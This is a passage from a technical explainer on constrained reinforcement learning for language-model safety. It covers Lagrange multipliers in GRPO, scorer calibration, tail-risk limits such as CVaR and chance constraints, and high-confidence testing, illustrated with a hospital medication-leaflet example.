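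A λ that keeps growing is therefore a warning that the limit may be unattainable, but not proof, because a barely attainable limit may also need a very large λ. Liu, Kline and Wei give an upper bound on the λ that a feasible problem needs. For any policy strictly inside the limit, the bound is the reward it gives up compared with the optimum, divided by its distance from the limit. In the original example, refusing gives up 0.35 in reward and lies 0.05 inside the limit, so the bound is 7. For rewards from 0 to 1, the bound can be as high as 20 if the safest policy is 0.05 inside the limit and 100 if it is 0.01 inside.

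A policy may also be able to meet each of two limits separately but not both together. With the original costs, the hospital might also want at most 30% refusals. The policy must then give careful answers at least 70% of the time, which brings the average cost to at least 0.07. Each limit has its own multiplier, and both multipliers keep rising. With equal step sizes, the policy ends up giving careful answers about 69.8% of the time on average. Its refusal rate of 30.2% is barely over the limit, but its average cost of 0.07 is 40% over.

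Harm gives way without anyone having decided that it should, because the updates compare the two excesses as raw numbers. Each answer moves the refusal rate ten times as much as it moves the cost, so an excess of 0.02 in cost has less influence than a similar-sized change in the refusal rate. When limits conflict, the outcome therefore depends on units and step sizes that the hospital probably never discussed. Measuring cost on a larger scale, for example, would shift the compromise towards safety.

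Developers often cap λ to stop it growing forever. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests constrained training on a 70-million-parameter model, does this, and Du and colleagues cap it at 10. The cap can hide the problem. In the original example, a cap of 5 would leave the policy giving careful answers every time, at twice the permitted cost, even though the limit is attainable. Once λ stays at its cap, training just maximises a weighted sum. A fixed penalty on the excess behaves much the same way. With the refusal's cost at 0.06 and a penalty of 10, the policy would keep giving careful answers and exceed the limit by 0.05.

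To find out what is attainable, the hospital can first train a policy only to minimise cost, as the lexicographic method of Skalse and colleagues does, and then set the limit slightly above the cost that policy achieves. If that level is still unacceptable, changing λ won't help, and the hospital needs a better model, more information in the prompt or a pharmacist to take over the case. If there are several limits, the hospital should also decide in advance which one it may relax if it can't meet them all.

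## Why a limit set in training can fail to bind

A limit can fail even when the policy could easily meet it. Sometimes the multiplier λ rises as it should but the policy's behaviour hardly changes, or λ responds to a rate that differs from the real one. Developers can easily introduce either fault when they put Lagrange multipliers inside GRPO.

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) demonstrates both with a vision-language model, which answers requests made up of text and an image. The model had to refuse harmful requests and answer legitimate ones. The limits were 0.10 for average harm in its answers to harmful requests and 0.10 for its rate of over-refusal.

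### How standardising cancels λ

On a harmful request, the scorer estimates the probability $p$ that a response gives real help with it. The basic reward is $1 - p$, and the penalty for harm subtracts another $\lambda p$, which gives

$$r = 1 - (1 + \lambda)\,p.$$

Suppose the policy writes three responses to one request, with harm scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

| Harm score | Reward, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 4 | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 4 |
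|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

Raising λ from 0 to 4 makes the gaps between rewards five times as large. It also raises their standard deviation from 0.2 to 1.0, and GRPO divides by that, so the advantages stay the same. In general, the factor $1 + \lambda$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator:

$$A_i = \frac{-(1+\lambda)(p_i - \bar p)}{(1+\lambda)\,\mathrm{std}(p)} = -\frac{p_i - \bar p}{\mathrm{std}(p)}.$$

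With these advantages, a larger λ fails to make harmful requests count for more relative to either legitimate ones or the KL penalty. When Han added the limits to standard GRPO, λ for harm climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7, but estimated harm stayed between 0.15 and 0.21. On new prompts, the policy gave harmful answers 10.2% of the time, compared with 8.9% for a policy trained without any limit.

The cancellation is complete here because the reward and the penalty measure the same thing. If the reward measures usefulness instead, a larger λ can still change which response ranks first, but its effect is limited because the advantages approach those the cost alone would produce as λ grows.

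When there are several limits, raising λ for one weakens the others. Suppose a reward and two costs are uncorrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1. Their sum has a standard deviation of 1.73, and dividing by it gives each an effective weight of 0.58. If λ for the first cost rises to 4, its effective weight rises only to 0.94, and the second cost's falls to 0.24 although its own λ hasn't changed.

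### Applying λ after standardising

Constrained GRPO, introduced in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026), reverses the two steps. It standardises the reward and each cost within the group, then applies the weights. This matches GDPO's first two steps, except that training adjusts the weights. In the three-response example, a weight of 1 on the reward and 4 on the cost now gives advantages of 5, 0 and −5.

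Girgis and colleagues also require the weights, including the reward's, to sum to 1. In the example, this would bring back the cancellation, because the reward and the cost rank the responses identically and their combined weight never changes. Han keeps the reward's weight at 1 and lets λ grow freely.

Combining the signals before standardising them can also make a limit too strict. In the first comparison of the two orders, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged, with a limit of 1% on each failure. Combining first pushed both failure rates close to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small. Standardising first gave steadier results over five runs and let the failure rates rise towards their limits, which helped the agent reach its goal.

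The error went the other way in a driving test, where a model with 3 billion parameters had to stay on the drivable area in 99% of scenes. When training combined the signals before standardising them, the weight on that limit rose almost to its maximum, but the model still fell short and kept making faster progress along the route. On difficult real scenes it complied 88.7% of the time, compared with 92.8% for the version that standardised first, so both missed the 99% target.

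The only test on text used school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers, and the limit was a minimum share of correct answers. The table also includes PPO with Lagrange multipliers, which doesn't standardise within groups.

| Model size | Required in training (%) | Combined first (%) | Standardised first (%) | PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75 | 64.0 | 71.2 | 60.4 |
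| 3 billion | 90 | 75.1 | 80.2 | 64.2 |
| 7 billion | 95 | 73.1 | 88.7 | 89.1 |

Standardising first gave more correct answers at every size but still missed every target on these test questions. Girgis and colleagues report that the limits did hold on the training questions. A limit controls the average over training prompts, so a hospital needs to measure the rate again on new patients' records.

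Developers can also preserve λ by not dividing by the standard deviation. But according to *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), the division has repeatedly made training more stable and helped models learn from fewer samples, and Liu and colleagues' model never learned the required format without it. In Han's experiments without limits, dropping the division raised harm from 8.9% to 13.1%. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch is not a better compromise, because a larger λ then mainly shrinks the advantages on legitimate requests.

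### Limits on the quality of reasoning

In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) applied the same fix to a problem closer to procedural fidelity, which is whether a model's reasoning agrees with its answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about where objects are in a picture. Over 1,000 steps, rewarding only the answer and its format raised accuracy from 57.7% to 65.1%, but it also raised the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the final answer from 7.4% to 26.1%.

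Training then required at least 95% of correct answers to follow from their reasoning, and set further requirements for describing the picture accurately. If the 95% requirement also counted wrong answers, the policy could meet it with wrong answers that follow from wrong reasoning.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Reasoning contradicts answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and format only | 65.2 | 26.1 |
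| Quality rewards added before standardising | 65.0 | 4.2 |
| Standardised separately, every λ fixed at 1 | 66.3 | 1.1 |
| Standardised separately, λ adjusted | 67.2 | 1.7 |

Most of the improvement in consistency came from adding a reward for it, and separate standardisation brought a smaller gain. Adjusting λ added about a point of accuracy and didn't improve consistency, so this is weak evidence that limits work better than well-chosen weights.

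Standardising each score separately can't produce a training signal from a score that is the same for every response in a group, because equal scores give zero advantages with or without it. Kancheti and colleagues argue that separate standardisation helps in this case too.

The required accuracy for describing the picture was also 95%, but only 86.0% of the visual statements were accurate on test questions. The test questions may have been harder. Testing also used a different model as the judge than training did, and a limit set in training holds only by the standards of the training judge.

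### The rate that λ controls

The update compares λ's limit with the scorer's average, not with the true rate of harm or refusal. Call the true rate $h$, the limit ε and the scorer's error $b$, so that the scorer reports an average of $h + b$. Han lets λ move between 0 and a cap of 10. Once training settles, there are three possibilities:

- λ lies between 0 and the cap. It has stopped moving, so the reported average must equal the limit: $h + b = \varepsilon$. The true rate is $\varepsilon - b$.
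- λ is 0. The reported average is at or below the limit, so $h \le \varepsilon - b$ and the limit has no effect.
- λ is at the cap. The reported average is at or above the limit, so $h \ge \varepsilon - b$, and the cap determines the outcome.

In every case, the limit that training works towards is $\varepsilon - b$, where $b$ is the scorer's error. Han's main scorer was an open model with 4 billion parameters that gave a probability for each yes-or-no question about a response. On legitimate requests, its average refusal probability was 0.18, but the policy refused only 2% of them. The error was therefore 0.16, which turned a limit of 0.10 into a target of −0.06. No policy can refuse a negative share of requests, so λ had to keep rising.

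The speed of λ's rise fits this account. With an excess of 0.08 and a step size of 0.5, each update should add 0.04 to λ, or 3.2 over the 80 steps of training. In one run λ reached 2.8. At 0.04 per update, it would have needed 250 updates to reach the cap.

This pressure not to refuse applied only to legitimate requests, but the same policy also handles harmful ones, so the pressure worked against the limit on harm. Even with separate standardisation, that limit lowered harmful answers only from 8.9% to 7.6%. Adding the limits with the uncorrected scorer to an 8-billion-parameter policy that already met them raised harm from 3.7% to 4.7%.

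The hospital could have the same problem. If its safety scorer catches every dangerous leaflet but also flags 3% of the good ones, the reported rate of dangerous leaflets can never fall below 3%. With a limit of 1%, λ would rise forever even if every leaflet were safe. So if λ keeps growing, the scorer may be wrong or the limit may be unattainable.

### Why good ranking is not enough

Developers usually test a scorer by how well it ranks responses. Han's open scorer did well, giving a harmful response a higher score than a harmless one 84% to 90% of the time. But the same ranking can produce very different averages. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 average 0.27. Raising each score to the power 0.3 changes the average to 0.64, and cubing each score changes it to 0.04, but neither changes the order. With a limit of 0.10 on the average, the same three responses would count as far too harmful in the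 first case and acceptable in the second.

Han tried both changes in training, using Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that specialises in such yes-or-no questions. Han used the altered scores only for λ and the penalty, and kept the original scores for the basic reward. The λ values come from one run and the harm rates from three.

| Harm score used for the limit | Final λ for harm | Harmful answers on new prompts (%) |
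|---|---|---|
| Too high ($p^{0.3}$) | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| Unchanged | 1.4 | 7.5 |
| Calibrated | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| Too low ($p^3$) | 0.0 | 12.2 |

Each distortion led to the predicted state in all three runs. This is the paper's clearest evidence, because the ranking and the basic reward were the same throughout.

### Calibrating the scorer

*Calibration* replaces a raw score with how often the event happens among responses with similar scores. If 100 labelled responses have refusal scores between 0.1 and 0.3 and only one is a refusal, the calibrated score for that range is 0.01. Han used *isotonic regression*, which fits a rising series of steps, so a higher raw score never gets a lower calibrated one. With 200 labels for each question, the average error fell to about 0.01.

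The labelled responses should come from the whole training run. The refusal score was too high by about the same amount throughout, but the harm score was 0.24 too low early on and nearly right over the run as a whole. A map fitted only to the starting policy's responses could miss that change in the harm score's error.

The calibrated score should also be kept out of the basic reward. The calibration map is a step function, so responses with different raw scores can get the same calibrated score, which leaves GRPO no difference to learn from. In one run with Jev, using the calibrated score everywhere gave 7.0% harmful answers, compared with 5.7% when it was used only for the penalty and λ. These ties may also explain why standard GRPO did worse with a calibrated limit than without one, since the coarse score dominates the reward as λ grows.

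The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to 1,037 new adversarial prompts, averaged over three runs with the open scorer.

| How training computes advantages | No limit | Uncalibrated limits | Calibrated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine, then standardise (standard GRPO) | 8.9 | not reported | 10.2 |
| Standardise, then combine | 8.9 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| No division | 13.1 | 11.9 | 6.1 |

(Without limits there is only one reward to standardise, so the first two methods are the same.)

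Calibration helped only when the method also preserved λ. With both repairs, harm was lower than under standard GRPO in every run. On HADES, a separate test that hides harmful intentions in images, harm fell from 28.9% to 12.8%. Dropping the faulty refusal limit helped less than calibration. Without division, harm was 9.1% after dropping the limit and 6.1% after calibration.

Standard GRPO was already below 10% on the test prompts, so these results don't show that the policy obeyed a 10% limit there. The limit applied to harder training prompts, which Han chose because the original model sometimes answered them harmfully and sometimes didn't. In one run that kept λ, the true rate on those prompts was 3.2% over the last 20 steps. The rate should have been close to 10% if λ had settled above zero, so that run probably stopped while λ was still falling.

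### Over-refusal and the quality of the evidence

The paper reports over-refusal after calibration as 4.0% in its results table and at most 2% in its abstract. The 4.0% is for 100 harmless requests that look dangerous. The 2% is for 400 requests, apparently those 100 plus 300 safe situations from another benchmark. The model refused less than 1% of those 300. The two figures are consistent, because four refusals in the first group and fewer than three in the second make fewer than seven in 400, or under 1.75%.

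The 4.0% refusal rate is the more useful figure for a hospital, because questions about bleeding or overdoses look dangerous but are often legitimate. Standard GRPO refused only 1.3% of the similar-looking requests. The increase is still small compared with the result of an easier approach, instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests. When Han did this, harm fell to 5.0%, but the model refused 25% of the same 100 requests.

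The same language-model judge labelled the responses for calibration and measured the final results, which could favour the calibrated policies. Han checked for this bias. A map based on another model's labels gave 6.6% harm instead of 6.1%, and a judge that could see the images also found a large improvement. A human annotator labelled 200 responses and, after weighting, found 11.2% harmful, compared with 9.9% for the original judge. A 10% limit calibrated to the original judge would therefore be about 11.3% by the annotator's standard.

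The work is a single-author preprint, and the policy has only 2 billion parameters. An AI research agent wrote and ran the code, with human checks of the reported numbers. The cancellation and the three end states follow from algebra, but the size of the benefit depends on these experiments.

Applying the method to leaflets would also take more labels. Han's limits were 10%. If 1% of leaflets are dangerous, 200 labels contain two dangerous ones on average, and the rate estimated from a simple count has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. The hospital would need about 10,000 labels to reduce the error to 0.1 points.

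### Limits on unsupported answers

*CARGO-VL* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used limits to improve factual accuracy. Its 9-billion-parameter model answers a question from an image and a retrieved text. Each question comes in four versions, with both sources right, only the image right, only the text right, or both wrong. The model should answer the first three and abstain on the last. Training allows unsupported answers on up to 35% of the questions with two wrong sources, and abstentions on up to 10% of the others. A further limit keeps accuracy within 5 points of its starting level.

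The method subtracts the penalties from the rewards before standardising, and compares only two attempts at a time. With two attempts, the size of the gap between their rewards doesn't affect the advantages. λ can therefore change which attempt scores higher or break a tie, but it can't make a serious failure count for more than a slight one.

λ also has little time to act. Training updates it 64 times with a step size of 0.05. If it starts at zero, λ for unsupported answers could reach only 2.1 even if the model answered every question that it should have declined.

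Jiang and colleagues compared this with fixed penalties of 1.5 for an unsupported answer and 0.5 for a needless abstention, averaging three runs of each.

| Measure (%) | Fixed penalties | Adjustable λ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when only the image is right | 44.9 | 48.1 |
| Answers that match neither source, when a source is wrong | 19.6 | 7.3 |
| Abstentions, when a source is wrong | 28.5 | 53.2 |
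| Abstentions on a second benchmark | 42.0 | 1.1 |

Adjusting λ reduced unsupported answers, but its effect on abstention is unclear because the abstention rate nearly doubled on one benchmark and fell almost to zero on the other. The first benchmark gives better scores for more abstentions, even though the model was trained to answer whenever one source was right.

Some of the figures are also inconsistent. With adjustable λ, the model was correct on 100% of the questions where only the text was right and 48.1% of those where only the image was right. Even if it abstained or gave an unsupported answer on all the other questions in these two groups, and on every question where both sources were wrong, those responses could make up only about half of the three groups combined. But the reported rates of abstention and unsupported answers add up to 60.5%.

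Jiang and colleagues don't report the final rates for their limits of 35% and 10%, so it's unclear whether either limit held. The first rate can't be inferred from their 98.2% accuracy on questions with two wrong sources, because an answer that matches neither source is correct under that measure but a failure under the limit. The experiment does support penalising unsupported answers.

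## Limiting rare failures instead of average harm

Even with an accurate scorer and a working multiplier, a limit on average cost can allow rare but severe failures. Suppose that out of 100 responses from a policy, 95 have a cost of −1 and 5 have a cost of 19. The total is −95 + 95 = 0, so the policy exactly meets an average limit of zero, the limit in Safe RLHF's first round, even though one response in twenty is severely harmful.

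An average limit does restrict severe failures if costs can't be negative. With an average of at most 0.1, no more than 1% of responses can have a cost of 10 or above, because that 1% alone would bring the average to at least 0.1. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that any smaller share of such responses is compatible with the limit. Negative costs, as in the example above, weaken this protection.

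### Three kinds of limit

A *chance constraint* limits the share of responses whose cost exceeds a chosen severity $t$:

$$\Pr(C > t) \le \alpha.$$

Training can limit the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst fraction α of responses, instead of the average cost of all responses. A *per-response limit* requires every response to have a cost of at most $t$. The three policies below all have an average cost of zero.

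| Costs of 100 responses | Share above 10 | Average of the worst 5% | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 95 at −1, 5 at 19 | 5% | 19 | 19 |
| 98 at −1, 2 at 49 | 2% | 19 | 49 |

A chance constraint of 3% at severity 10 rejects the second policy and accepts the third, whose failures are rarer but much worse. CVaR at 5% is the same for both. A per-response limit of 20 accepts the second and rejects the third.

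The choice of α matters too. The worst 10% of the second policy's responses are five at 19 and five at −1, which average 9, and at α = 100% CVaR is just the ordinary average. A standard formula computes it without sorting the costs. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, state it for rewards; for costs it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\eta \Big\{\, \eta + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, C - \eta)\big] \Big\}.$$

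The best η is a threshold that separates the worst share from the rest. For the second policy at α = 10%, it is −1, and the formula gives −1 + 10 × 0.05 × 20 = 9.

A chance constraint is equivalent to a limit on the average of a cost that equals 1 when $C > t$ and 0 otherwise. The hospital's original limit of one dangerous leaflet in a hundred already had this form, so training with a Lagrange multiplier can enforce it without modification.

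### What the limits need from scorers and data

For a chance constraint, the scorer has to put responses on the right side of one boundary, and its errors have to balance out closely enough for the measured rate to be right. CVaR also requires differences between the highest scores to reflect how much more harm one response does than another. A cost model trained only on pairwise comparisons doesn't provide this. A gap of 10 between two of its costs means that annotators would almost always agree on which response is worse, but it doesn't measure how much worse. The highest scores also tend to include many overestimates, which raise the measured CVaR.

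A per-response limit leaves no room for scoring errors. One false alarm is enough to make a safe policy appear to break it.

All three need a lot of data when failures are rare. An estimate of CVaR at 1% from 1,000 responses uses only the worst ten. If 1% of responses are severe failures, about 85% of GRPO groups of 16 would contain none, so the policy couldn't learn from those groups to avoid them. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) also points out that ordinary samples from a model can carry very little information about its low-reward outputs, so its method learns a second distribution to sample from. If this distribution produces a given failure 50 times as often as the policy does, each sample of that failure must be given a weight of 1/50 when estimating the policy's true failure rate.

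### Chance-constrained fine-tuning

Entesari and Fazlyab apply a chance constraint to language models in supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. Their model learns to reproduce example responses, and no scorer rates the model's own outputs during training. They aim to teach the model a new task without undoing its earlier safety training.

They keep a fixed set of prompts with safe responses and measure how much less likely each safe response has become:

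$$\Delta_i = \log \pi_0(\tilde y_i \mid \tilde x_i) - \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_i \mid \tilde x_i),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before the new training. The constraint allows at most a share α of the examples to have $\Delta_i$ above τ. In the main experiments α is 0.05 and τ is 0.1, so at most 5% of the safe responses may lose more than about a tenth of their probability.

The share of violations changes only in jumps, which gives training no gradient to follow. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a gradual upper bound:

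$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; 1 + \beta(\Delta_i - \tau)\big) \le \alpha.$$

Each term is never negative and is at least 1 when $\Delta_i$ exceeds τ, so the average of the terms is at least the true share of violations. Keeping the average below α therefore keeps that share below α. An exponential function would also work and would be smooth everywhere.

The paper sets β = 10. Since 1 + 10(Δ − 0.1) = 10Δ, the constraint then requires the average degradation to be at most 0.005, with every improvement counted as zero. Setting η = 0 in the CVaR formula shows that the worst 5% of examples have an average degradation of at most 0.005 / 0.05 = 0.1. So the method enforces a limit on CVaR, which is stricter than the chance constraint. If 3 examples in 100 degrade by 0.5 and the rest stay the same, the 3% violation rate is acceptable, but the bound is 0.15, above the limit of 0.05, so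 training has to correct the model.

Reinforcement learning would not need this bound, because a pass-or-fail cost works there as it is.

To enforce the constraint, the method changes the training step as little as possible. Let $g$ be the left side of the bound minus α, so that $g \le 0$ is safe, and let $L$ be the loss on the new task. The update direction is

$$d = -\nabla L - \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{-\nabla g \cdot \nabla L + \kappa g}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2}\right).$$

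Suppose the task alone would move the model along (3, 0) and $g$ rises fastest along (1, −1). The step would raise $g$ at a rate of 3. If $g$ is −0.5 and κ is 2, the permitted rate is 1. The formula gives λ = 1 and a corrected step of (2, 1), which raises $g$ at that rate. At the boundary, where $g$ = 0, the step becomes (1.5, 1.5), the same correction that PCGrad makes to conflicting gradients. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, this λ does not depend on its earlier values, because the method recomputes it at every step. The method can act before a violation occurs, though estimates from small batches can still allow one.

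Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on three models. They first trained each on 5,000 safe responses, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 task examples mixed with harmful ones at a ratio meant to make half the data harmful. The table shows results for Qwen-3.5-4B. Results that involved task training are averaged over three runs. "Harmful" is the share of responses to 700 harmful prompts that a moderation classifier flagged. The SafeGrad defence corrects conflicting gradients, and SafeLoRA edits the model after fine-tuning.

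| Training | Sentiment task: harmful (%) | Sentiment task: accuracy (%) | Mathematics: harmful (%) | Mathematics: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training only | 35.0 | 94.0 | 35.0 | 17.0 |
| No defence | 54.6 | 97.3 | 63.7 | 63.3 |
| SafeGrad | 44.5 | 96.7 | 49.5 | 54.2 |
| SafeLoRA | 36.3 | 95.2 | 35.8 | 13.5 |
| Chance constraint | 34.0 | 95.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

The constraint kept harm at the level of the safety-trained model, but in the mathematics runs it prevented most of the accuracy gain that undefended training achieved. On the larger Qwen model, SafeLoRA produced fewer harmful responses on all three tasks.

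A third of the responses were still harmful because the constraint limits deterioration from a starting point that was already poor. Raising the permitted rate α from 0.01 to 0.2 on the sentiment task also had little visible effect, with the harmful share staying between 30% and 32% and showing no trend. The main comparison doesn't include a version of the method with an ordinary limit on the average, so it can't show how much the focus on the tail contributed. Entesari and Fazlyab leave for future work a version that scores the model's own responses.

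### Limits on every response

A per-response limit uses a separate multiplier for each training example instead of one for the average. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) takes this approach, again in supervised fine-tuning. An example gains weight for as long as it violates its limit and gets none if it meets the limit easily.

Some examples may be mislabelled or have limits that cannot be met, and their multipliers would then grow without bound. Hounie and colleagues let each example exceed its limit by an amount $u$, with a penalty proportional to $u^2$. One excess of 1 then adds the same penalty as a hundred excesses of 0.1, so both the number and the severity of violations matter. They point out that exempting a small share of examples instead would allow the exempted violations to be arbitrarily large.

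These multipliers apply to known examples, so a new patient's record has no multiplier. A language model also normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, so training alone can't guarantee that it will never write a particular dangerous sentence. Enforcing a strict limit on every response requires checking each finished text and having a safe fallback for texts that fail, such as passing the case to a pharmacist.

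Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, train a policy to choose the fallback itself. A success earns 1, an error 0 and the fallback a value $c$ in between, so attempting a task pays only if the chance of success is above $c$. Plain policy-gradient training on this reward often collapsed into always falling back. Their replacement objective for each task is

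$$(1-c)\log p_{\text{success}} + c\,\log(1 - p_{\text{error}}),$$

which keeps a strong gradient towards success even when the policy nearly always falls back. On AIME problems, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and successes by only 3.1 percentage points. That is a large improvement, but an error rate of 8.9% is far from a guarantee about every response.

### Tail risk in reinforcement learning from human feedback

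*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) brought CVaR into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its method, RA-RLHF, maximises the average reward, minus the KL penalty, of the lowest-scoring share of responses to each prompt. It samples several responses, ranks them and updates the policy using the ones at the bottom.

Liu, Wu and colleagues replace the ranking with a second network that predicts a threshold η for each prompt. If $G$ is a response's reward after the KL penalty, the response counts in training as

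$$\eta - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\max(0,\; \eta - G).$$

With α = 0.05 and the threshold η = 0, responses with $G$ = 1 and $G$ = 3 both count as 0, while one with $G$ = −1 counts as −20. Improving a response that is already above the threshold therefore adds nothing. The threshold rises by one unit for each response above it and falls by 19 units for each one below, so it settles where 5% of responses lie below it. The factor of 20 also makes updates noisy, because a few bad responses dominate them.

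Their main experiments use a model with only 70 million parameters, with larger models in the appendices. They report that a single policy that takes α as an input performs about as well as policies trained separately for each value of α.

Both methods measure the tail separately for each prompt and then average over prompts, which can hide failures again. Suppose every response the policy writes has a cost of 19 for 5 prompts in 100 and a cost of −1 for the other 95. Since all responses to a given prompt have the same cost, the CVaR of the worst 5% is also 19 for the five prompts and −1 for the rest, and the average is again zero. This objective protects a patient from a rare bad response to their question, but not a group of patients whose question the policy always answers badly.

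*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAD, a method that pools the costs of all prompts and uses the tail measure as a constraint. RAD sorts the costs of the policy and of a reference model, compares them rank by rank, and adds up the improvements. A Lagrange multiplier enforces a minimum total. Developers can weight every rank equally or give more weight to the highest costs, which produces measures such as CVaR.

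The measure counts improvements and ignores deteriorations, so the score depends heavily on how the ranks are weighted. If every response of the reference model has a cost of 0, the policy with 95 costs of −1 and 5 of 19 improves by 1 on 95% of the ranks. Its unweighted score is 0.95, enough to meet a required minimum of 0.5, even though the policy introduced all the severe failures. If only the 5% of ranks with the highest costs count, its score is 0 and it misses the minimum. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a positive score alone doesn't prove that the policy is better at every rank. They report more harmless responses than Safe RLHF with competitive helpfulness, including on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests.

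### High-Confidence Safe RLHF

A policy can meet any of these limits in training and break it afterwards, because the training sample, by chance, made the policy look safer than it is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this uncertainty with a two-stage method called High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF).

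The first stage trains the policy against a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost:

$$\hat\mu_C + K\hat\sigma_C \le \tau.$$

Here $\hat\mu_C$ and $\hat\sigma_C$ are the mean and standard deviation of the measured costs, and τ is the limit. The factor $K$ grows with the required confidence and shrinks as the number of samples grows. Measured costs tend to be too low because training selects the versions of the policy that look safe from among many. The extra term adds a margin for this error.

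The second stage tests the finished policy on prompts that training never used. With $m$ test responses, the test computes an upper bound on the true average cost:

$$U = \hat\mu_C + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{\hat\sigma_C}{\sqrt m},$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and δ is the accepted risk of error. If $U$ is at most τ, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developers have to decide what to do, for instance go back to the original model. The probability of returning a policy whose true average cost exceeds τ is then at most δ, provided the sample mean is close to normally distributed.

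The guarantee still applies to the average cost. Suppose 5% of responses have a cost of 19, the rest have a cost of −1.2, and a test of 4,000 responses matches these shares exactly. The mean cost is −0.19 and the standard deviation is 4.4. At δ = 0.1, the upper bound on the mean is −0.10, so the policy meets a limit of zero even though 200 of the test responses are severe failures.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 0.1. Every policy passed the test, and none was unsafe on a large separate dataset. In a second experiment, with one run per limit, HC-RLHF met all five limits from 0 down to −12, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. In a comparison on 100 new prompts using a 3-billion-parameter model, a language-model judge rated HC-RLHF more harmless on 46 prompts and Safe RLHF more harmless on 29. It rated HC-RLHF more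 helpful on 55 and Safe RLHF more helpful on 30.

### What 300 clean tests support

A hospital that wants to limit the rate of dangerous leaflets can use the same two stages with a pass-or-fail cost. It freezes the policy, generates one leaflet for each of 300 new patient records, and has a pharmacist check them all. If the true rate of dangerous leaflets is $p$, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^{300}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 1%. If the pharmacist finds none, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is therefore about 1%.

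Zero failures in 3,000 tests would support a failure rate below 0.1%, and zero in 30,000 would support one below 0.01%. One failure in 300 tests raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%. By the same calculation, the 30 clean runs of HC-RLHF support a failure rate below about 9.5%, just under the promised 10%. Those runs also weren't fully independent, because their training data was resampled.

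The t-test is unsuitable here because if all 300 costs are zero, their standard deviation is also zero, and the formula gives an upper bound of zero. HC-RLHF also has a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any bounded cost but gives an upper bound of 7.1% for the same 300 zeros. The exact calculation is better for pass-or-fail costs.

Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety when the hospital has tried several policies. A policy with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of producing no failures in a test of 300 records. If the hospital tries five such policies, each on fresh records, the chance that at least one passes is 22%. Testing several leaflets for the same patient also gives less information than testing the same number for different patients.

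Even a valid bound leaves out three important risks:

- **Scorer error.** If the checker catches only half of the dangerous leaflets, zero detections in 300 supports a bound of about 2%. HC-RLHF has a further problem because the same cost model scores both training and testing. It learns only from comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels that give Safe RLHF's limit of zero its meaning.
- **Changed prompts.** The bound applies to prompts like those in the test. A new drug, a different ward or a translated record can change the failure rate, and Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues say explicitly that they assume an unchanged mix of prompts.
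- **Deliberate attack.** An attacker looks for the prompts that fail. Even random attempts add up, since a policy that fails 1% of the time fails at least once in 100 independent attempts with a probability of 63%.

### Safety during training

Testing the final policy can't undo harm from policies that developers ran earlier. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) set a stricter goal called SafeX-RLHF. Every policy used to collect training data must meet the limits, including temporary variants used only to estimate an update. An ordinary Lagrange multiplier doesn't ensure this, because it responds to violations after they happen.

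Their method starts from a policy that is already safe and adds a *log barrier* to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r\,] + \eta \sum_i \log m_i,$$

where $m_i$ is the margin by which the policy meets limit $i$ and η now sets the strength of the barrier. The barrier's pull away from a limit is proportional to $\eta / m_i$. With η = 0.01, its strength is 0.02 at a margin of 0.5 and 1 at a margin of 0.01. Each training step has four parts:

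1. Sample responses and ask evaluators whether each one is acceptable. Use the answers to compute a cautious lower estimate of every margin.
2. Change the policy's parameters slightly in many random directions, and ask evaluators to compare the new responses with the old ones.
3. Estimate from these comparisons which direction improves the objective.
4. Choose a step small enough that no margin can lose more than half its value.

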